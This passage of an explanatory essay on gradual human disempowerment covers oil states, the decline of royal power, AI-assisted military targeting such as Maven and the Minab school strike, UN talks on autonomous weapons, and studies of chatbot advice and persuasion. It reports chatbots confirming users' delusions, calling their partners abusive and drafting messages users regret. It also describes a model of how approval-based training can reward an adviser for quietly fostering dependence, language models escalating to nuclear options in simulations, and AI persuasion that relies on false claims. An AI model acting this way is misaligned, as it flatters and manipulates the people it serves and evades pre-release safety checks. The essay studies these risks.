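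The reason oil has this effect is less clear, and the comparison with AI depends on it. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: that rulers buy people off with low taxes and patronage, that they spend the money on repression, and that growth based on oil fails to bring the social changes, such as better education, that tend to produce democracy. AI could make both buying people off and repressing them much easier. The third explanation applies poorly to AI, because a rich country that automated its economy would start with an educated population used to voting. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

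### Norway and Oman

Most of this research is about whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies. People in rich countries have more reason to ask whether a democracy would decay, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, when it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Ross notes that large discoveries did not make Norway, Britain or the United States visibly less democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not.

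However, Norway is a weaker test of the theory than it looks. The government gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and clerks. Norway's institutions have withstood a large independent income, but they have never operated under a government that did not need its citizens at all.

Dictators sometimes treat people well too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers in states like Oman provided generous welfare to win popular support because they faced credible threats of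 revolt. So a government that doesn't need its citizens may still serve them because it fears a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, since AI could help rulers detect nearly every serious threat and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising.

### What happened to the kings

Even if a constitution survived these changes, Kulveit doubts that the formal power it gives people would keep translating into real power. The British monarch's role in legislation is nominal, as it is in customs duties. Acts of Parliament still open with a statement that the King enacts them, but no monarch has refused to approve a bill since Queen Anne in 1708.

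The critic who cited Charles I and James II in reply to Kulveit adds that George III lost the American colonies in a war and that the French executed Louis XVI. These events, the critic argues, gave later British kings good reason to yield. The equivalent for AI would be machines violently seizing some countries and the rest then surrendering without a fight.

The critic is right about the seventeenth century, when it took force to establish that a king could not rule against Parliament. Later events look more like Kulveit's account. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government and appointed Robert Peel, who could not win a majority and resigned within months. Nobody threatened the King's life. He had the legal right to choose his ministers but could no longer keep his choice in office, and no British monarch has dismissed a government since.

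Dependence also explains some of the decline. William III needed money every year for his war with France, so he had to keep asking Parliament for it, and Parliament has met every year since 1689. The monarchy is good evidence that formal power can last for centuries after real power is gone, and that its holder may stay rich. But kings lost their power to other people, who wanted it and had organised to get it, so the monarchy's decline is poor evidence that a state could escape human control altogether.

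### Who would be left in charge

Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour had no value, but he expects the people with formal power over the state to keep that power, leaving a few people in charge. He argues that the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies are few enough to cooperate and would want truthful advice. If their AI systems were aligned, they could get that advice and would learn in time that they risked losing control. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

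Kulveit replied by asking whose wishes a government's AI systems would follow. If they served the state as an institution, its leaders would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. He also doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies now, since the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation rather than directing it.

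Davidson responded by asking why leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why systems that served the state would not pursue its formal aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's description of how institutions work is convincing, but it doesn't explain why leaders who could change the systems would leave them alone. The answer may make little difference to most citizens, because they would have lost their influence over the government whether a president or a machine controlled it.

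An AI system could instead obey the president's legal orders and refuse illegal ones, as Walters did. This would be closer to how governments work today, and it would give citizens some protection even from a government that didn't need them. But legislators would have to decide in advance which orders the system must refuse, judges would have to understand it well enough to tell whether it had refused them, and someone other than the president would have to control any changes to it.

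## How much of the decision to use force has passed to machines?

A military strike takes several decisions, which soldiers call the kill chain. Someone has to find a possible target, identify it, decide how urgent it is, approve the attack, fire the weapon and assess the damage. In 2026 people still order nearly all strikes. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have attacked in a few conflicts, but no army is known to use them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Software plays a much larger role in the steps before the order, which determine what the person giving it knows.

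### Who does what in a strike

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works. Vision models scan satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. The user picks a box, compares nearby aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Anthropic's language model Claude has supplied Maven's language functions, such as searching documents and looking for patterns in thousands of detections.

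In the 2026 war on Iran, Maven also suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and assessed the legal grounds for striking them, according to newspaper reports summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans images and signals for possible targets | Decide where to look |
| Identify | Labels objects and combines data from many sources | Check the labels |
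| Prioritise | Suggests targets and ranks them | Set the aims and choose from the list |
| Approve | Summarises documents and assesses legal grounds | Commanders approve, with advice from lawyers |
| Fire | Recommends a weapon and passes on the order | Give the order |
| Assess | Collects images of the damage | Judge whether to strike again |

People have a part in every row of the table, but the work can now be done with far fewer of them. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 on the earlier team.

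Maven was less accurate than human analysts in Pentagon figures from 2024, Air Force Times reported. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then and speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no measurements of rigour.

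### Why review gets shorter

A missile that skims the sea at 700 metres a second may first appear on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about 36 seconds to respond. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a gun that can track and shoot down such missiles by itself. The captain decides in advance whether to switch it to automatic, and that one decision covers every missile that might arrive. Few people object, because the ship could be lost without it.

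Jamming also forces the pilot to make the final decision earlier. In Ukraine, radio interference often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, so manufacturers added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the drone the last few hundred metres on its own. The pilot can't then call off the attack if a child walks into view. Both sides have also got around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin optical cable, which an enemy can't jam and which keeps the pilot in control.

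When there are many targets, each gets less attention. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. According to CSIS, that is ten times what was possible before Maven. If a team of 20, split across two 12-hour shifts, had handled 1,000 targets, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time. The real operation involved many more people and years of preparation. But when a commander asks a team of fixed size for twice as many targets, the team has half as much time for each, even if the commander never orders shorter reviews.

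The fear of acting second is greatest with nuclear weapons, because a leader who waits to be certain may lose the means to retaliate. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to notify his superiors of an attack, but he distrusted the system and told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether a military AI system could allow for disobedience like Petrov's.

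The same fear now affects ordinary targeting. A speaker at a Palantir event argued that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). An army that believes this will treat every pause as a weakness, including those when someone might notice a mistake.

### The earlier case of Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza produced the first detailed accounts of how such review can work in practice. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system could produce 100 a day. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, described a second system, Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point listed 37,000 people as suspected militants.

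According to these officers, the army checked a few hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let staff rely on the list without examining the data behind it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake.

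The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. In both accounts, a person approved every target. The dispute is about how much that person did, and no outsider has been able to inspect the records.

If the officers told the truth, the loss of review in this case was at least partly deliberate, because somebody looked at the sample and authorised the change. The officers also said that commanders had set a limit on how many civilians could be killed in a strike on a junior militant named by the software, and that this limit was 15 or 20 in the early weeks.

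### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. KEYT, an American television station, reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

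The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016, according to a CNN report relayed by Particle News. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data.

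These facts support the view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It cites former officers and people familiar with the bombing, who said the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. By this account, better use of AI might have saved the children.

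In September Bloomberg published a less favourable account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised it. Despite its title, over-reliance on AI was one of four causes given, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

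Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said humans had approved the strike. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. Investigators submitted them to the regional command in April, according to KEYT, and members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

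The two accounts are compatible. An old record explains how the school got on to a list, and over-reliance on software may explain why nobody took it off. Cooper's and Amodei's statements don't help to choose between them, since someone who approved the target in ten seconds would also have made the final decision. The enemy's speed doesn't excuse a hurried check, because a building does not move. A reviewer could have spent another hour on it with little military disadvantage, unless a thousand other targets were waiting.

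Leaders also made some of these choices openly. According to Erfan, the staff cuts had gutted the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Minab is therefore better evidence of officials choosing to fight with less review than of officials losing control. Maven made that choice easier, because without it, less review would not have allowed nearly as many strikes.

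The number of strikes matters even if software makes mistakes less often than people do. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days. The White House said all of them were legitimate. If one in 1,000 was wrong, there were at least 13 mistaken strikes. Software that halves the error rate but allows ten times as many strikes produces five times as many mistakes.

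The time automation saves could also be used to check targets. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check might well have identified a school among the targets.

### What the American rules leave open

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use.

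The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. American diplomats have defended this by arguing that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable for Phalanx, but the directive gives officers no minimum review time, list of facts to check or limit on the number of targets per reviewer. Because it governs weapons, it also sets no standard for reviewing a target list that Maven has drawn up. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, but fewer precautions are feasible for each target as the list grows.

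A supplier can set stricter limits in its contract, but the customer may object. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

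### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. A group of experts spent the last three years drafting a common text. The draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests measures such as limiting the area, duration and number of attacks, and making sure people can switch the weapon off in time. It gives no figures for these limits.

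The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and governments immediately disagreed about its meaning. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate says that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations forced important deletions at the last minute. Türkiye had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

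The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiations to start from the draft, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identified two serious gaps. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it had lost a clause restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That clause would have ruled out targets whose use can change, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Human Rights Watch (2026) had objected in January that the text asked for human control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack it.

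At the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states wanted new law, but Russia objected, and on 21 November the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The talks will continue until 2028.

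Even a strong treaty along these lines would probably not have covered the Minab strike. The definition does not apply when an officer orders the strike, because the order counts as intervention by a human operator, however little the officer read before giving it.

### Would an army notice that it had lost control?

Fujimoto and Benz apply the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* to armed forces. They expect competition to push militaries to delegate decisions to machines until operations are too complex for people to oversee. They warn that because each reduction in control is small, nobody may notice the loss until people have given up their authority. They suggest tracking human control over the long term, but acknowledge that researchers still lack a formal definition of what to measure.

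This worry applies more strongly to war than to business because armies keep their records secret, the people they hit by mistake can rarely appeal, and nobody has a reason to ask how long reviewers spent on each target when a campaign is going well. After Minab, Congress knew something had gone wrong but still could not obtain the findings.

But armed forces have strong reasons of their own to keep command. A weapon endangers its own side if it ignores a ceasefire, starts a fight its government didn't want, or can't recognise friendly forces. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen, and a Pentagon advisory board later recommended that operators be more involved. In Ukraine, the drone maker Aero Center leaves the final strike to a person because automatic targeting catches less than half of camouflaged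 targets, Air Force Times reported. Albergotti found no sign that the American military or Palantir wanted to take people out of the kill chain altogether.

Commanders have good reason to distrust AI advice as well. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Later experiments with newer models gave similar results.

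These reasons apply much more to some decisions than to others. A general needs to start an operation, stop it and keep it away from allied troops. He has less need to know why the software listed a particular building, as long as most of the listed buildings are the right ones. An army could therefore keep firm command of its wars while its officers gave up judgement over individual targets. The reason in the Ukrainian example is also temporary, since a manufacturer that keeps the pilot because the software is poor will have less reason to do so as the software improves.

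Arms control has sometimes held back weapons that armies wanted. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before any army had used them widely. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, although one banned Soviet missile looked just like a permitted one from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

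No instrument can detect whether an officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a decision, and a software update could turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one overnight. The Biological Weapons Convention may be the better comparison. It has never had a verification system, partly because the same laboratories can be used for both medicine and weapons. Fujimoto and Benz accept that military AI is probably even harder to verify. They also note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

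They nevertheless suggest that each country might gain by insisting that its enemies keep people in control, since it has more to fear from an enemy's machines than from that enemy's officers. One modest precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspectors, but both countries' leaders already want what it requires. A rule about how long an officer must study a target, by contrast, would require the countries to fight more slowly.

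## What happens when machines advise people and make their culture?

Armies and ministries have rules about who must check a machine's recommendation, though people often follow them badly. But when a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, no one has to check the answer, and no one else may ever read it. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. Even if they all keep making their own decisions, machines could come to strongly influence what they believe and want, and so how they vote and what they buy.

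### What people let a chatbot decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or her value judgments or actions depart from her own values.

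They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell her that the forest is only scrubland. It might get the facts right but press her into thinking that jobs matter more than wildlife, which isn't what she believes. Or she might have the right facts and hold to her own values, but be short of time, let the chatbot write her comment to the planners, and send one that doesn't reflect her view.

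Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user's regret.

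| Kind of distortion | Example that counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

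These rates are low, but a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Rates were higher for personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those on health, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The same was true of less than 1 per cent of conversations on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the total.

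The chatbot was more likely to agree with what the user already suspected, or claim to know what someone else was thinking, than to make things up, which it seldom did. In the worst cases, it told people they were right that they were being watched and treated a technical glitch as proof. Other users asked it to judge their partners, and it called the partners toxic or abusive. Some had it write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and say how many hours to wait before sending. Users usually asked for all this and rarely pushed back.

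The precise figures are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of human grades, but the scale had only four levels, and a "mild" grade counted as agreeing with a "moderate" one. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms, compared with the roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion it found. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates or assuming that they hold for other chatbots.

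### Potential, harm and lost skills

The 8 per cent measures how often people put themselves in a position where a chatbot could mislead them or override their values. It is only weak evidence of how often that happened. A doctor could disempower her patients, because she controls their treatment and much of what they know about their own health, but whether she does depends on how she uses that position. Similarly, a shy man who asks a chatbot for help with a message may end up saying exactly what he means.

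The 0.018 per cent figure is closer to a count of harm. It represents about 270 conversations, in which users typically regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted. The researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. People whose beliefs had become distorted mostly expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships or lost money.

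Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Sailors who use satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars, but they still get where they want to go, so their loss doesn't count. By the same standard, someone who can no longer tell whether a letter to her sister sounds like her has lost something important. The standard is less useful for professional deskilling, where other people may need the skill if the machine fails.

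Users can give Claude's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users had come to believe something false without realizing it, but it was well below average where they showed signs of having acted against their values, a harm they had noticed.

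This matters because companies use such ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often disempowering answers appeared. Using raw ratings would have been worse, but the preference model still gave users no real protection.

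The problem may be growing. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released two new models, but the rise took several months, so the release can't fully explain it. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those topics.

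The share of worrying conversations may have risen because users became more willing to confide in a chatbot, or because different users started giving ratings. Better models alone could also have caused the rise. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and that 400 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If the models stop making those mistakes, the 400 complaints disappear, and the worrying share rises from 5 per cent to more than 8 per cent although the number of worrying conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

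### Reliance and companionship

Some people consult a chatbot about almost everything. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, including some in which users asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of these users seemed to have no working support from other people. Most had some support, and the chatbot filled the gaps. A few had plenty of help and still relied heavily on the chatbot.

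The researchers also examined 4,150 conversations that showed strong attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and next most often as a romantic partner. Some kept files of anniversaries and shared memories so that the relationship could continue across conversations. The stronger the reliance or attachment, the more often the researchers found potential for distortion and signs that it had happened.

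A single conversation can't show whether a chatbot made someone dependent on it. People in trouble may turn to a chatbot because they are already alone, and being alone may also make them easier to mislead. To find out whether the chatbot replaced a friend or the person had none to begin with, researchers would have to follow the same people for years.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companionship to spread because affection and patience are scarce and AI systems can supply them without limit. Their wider argument also suggests that if most people got their comfort this way, they might have less practice in dealing with others and fewer people who depended on them. Friends have a reason to listen, compromise and sometimes say something unwelcome because they need things from each other. A chatbot needs nothing from its user, and the company that runs it needs only her subscription or attention.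 This loss could matter a good deal if people later needed to organise, but no one has yet measured it.

### How taking advice can cost a person control

It is tempting to think that advice can't take anything away from people, since they are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how they could lose control anyway. Let r be the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice, g the amount by which each exchange encourages further reliance, and f the rate at which reliance fades. After each exchange, r becomes

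r′ = (1 − f)r + g(1 − r)

A driver new to a navigation app checks its directions. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she couldn't find the way without the app. If each trip moves her 1 per cent of the remaining way from no reliance to full reliance, and her reliance never fades, she follows the app 63 per cent of the time after 100 trips and 97 per cent after 365. If her reliance also fades by 1 per cent per trip, it levels off at 50 per cent.

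Oberman measures her power by what she can be sure of getting, whatever the adviser says. Suppose that every day she can do either a hard task she values or an easy one she doesn't. On her own, she would always choose the hard task. Once r reaches 0.6, the adviser could steer her to the easy task six days in ten, so she can be sure of doing the hard one on only four. Her goal hasn't changed, and if asked, she would still say the hard task was the one that mattered.

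She would lose nothing in practice if an adviser recommended the hard task every day. But her success would depend on the adviser's recommendation, which could change tomorrow. Oberman takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it.

The model also suggests why chatbots might encourage reliance without anyone intending it. Suppose that training rewards an adviser for its users' approval, and that users who rely on it approve of it more. A message that encourages dependence is slightly less helpful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 points at once. It also raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. If each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, these later gains are worth 0.097 points in a session of 15 rounds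 and 0.102 in a session of 16. The gains therefore outweigh the initial loss only in sessions longer than 15 rounds.

A safety test before release would reveal no problem with this adviser, because no one relies on it yet. Wiping its memory often enough would remove the incentive, but users would lose the benefits of a personalized assistant.

The model's worst case is somewhat too pessimistic. Oberman assumes that people keep following the same share of the advice however harmful it becomes, but a driver whose app sends her into a field will trust it less the next day. The model also leaves out people who treat advice as information, such as a driver who guesses from an odd detour that there is traffic ahead and picks her own route. On the other hand, Oberman assumes that people's skills don't fade and their goals don't change, and the outcome could be worse if either assumption is wrong.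 The model fits best where bad advice is hard to recognise, as it was for the users who gave a thumbs-up to false beliefs.

### How persuasive are machines?

A chatbot can also try to change someone's mind, and in experiments the best ones now do this better than the most skilled people the researchers could find. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic, those who talked to AI moved about 13 points towards the policy. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved theirs by 8.3.

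The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. Some came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and it still won. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

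The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that chatbots could both raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories among nearly 4,000 Americans. People whom a chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those it had argued out of one. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the chatbot to be accurate greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

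People may also resist a machine's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone exchanged messages with a chatbot, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was a machine argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought a machine's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

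AI can also persuade people to act. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. But about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

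All of these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied people who hadn't. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

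The most likely reason for the difference is that people rarely discuss economic policy while asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. If so, a chatbot company that wanted to change its users' politics would get few chances. The difference might also shrink over time. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 3 of its 21 points would remain. Even a one-point shift could turn a 51 to 49 referendum result into a tie, but only if nearly all voters used chatbots that pushed the same way.

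There is little sign so far that AI persuasion is changing politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to extremely persuasive systems and that no evidence of large effects has appeared. It is too early to be sure, since American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages in October 2026 (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). People can also resist persuasion when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose and showing them its instructions reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label had little effect.

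People can be persuaded without losing control. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes her mind because a chatbot told her something true is better able to get what she wants. The persuasion experiments are therefore most worrying where they show that people can't tell which claims are true.

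### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with culture as a whole, including beliefs, values and customs as well as art, more than with any single conversation. They borrow a theory in which ideas evolve by competing for attention, and the ones people copy most become common. An idea can spread without being good for anyone, but until now it has always needed living people to hold it and pass it on.

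This limited how harmful ideas could be. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. A belief that persuaded a whole village to stop farming would have disappeared even sooner, because the village would not have survived. But the limit was loose enough that Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. A custom can cause terrible pain and still last, as long as the people who practise it can feed themselves and raise children.

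AI could weaken this limit in two ways. If machines do the work, a community can survive even if its beliefs make its members unproductive. Davidson, who rejects much of the argument, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and agrees that it makes cultural change more frightening. Machines can also write, select and pass on ideas. An idea might then spread because machines can easily reproduce it, even if few people hold it or benefit from it.

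Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people were still making many of the choices about what spread. Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually train their chatbots not to behave like it.

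Harmful ideas may also start to appear faster than people can learn to resist them. People took years to learn to distrust spam emails, and longer to recognise what social media could do to them. AI systems may be able to test thousands of versions of a story or slogan in a day and keep whichever holds attention best. This could produce harmful ideas even if every system were trying only to please its audience.

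### Do people still control demand?

Davidson's main reply is that AI systems may come to produce most culture, but people will still be its consumers. If people also have most of the money, producers will have to give them what they want, and few will want an ideology that recommends human extinction. Davidson admits that some products, such as TikTok, already exploit people's weaknesses, but argues that people who fall for them will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who are flourishing.

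Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture. People learn what to want from their parents, friends, books and films, though economists usually take their preferences as given. If machines made most of what people read and watched from childhood on, the machines would shape the demand that was supposed to restrain them. Kulveit added that influence over culture doesn't require wealth. He argued that Elon Musk's opinions, for example, owe something to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money.

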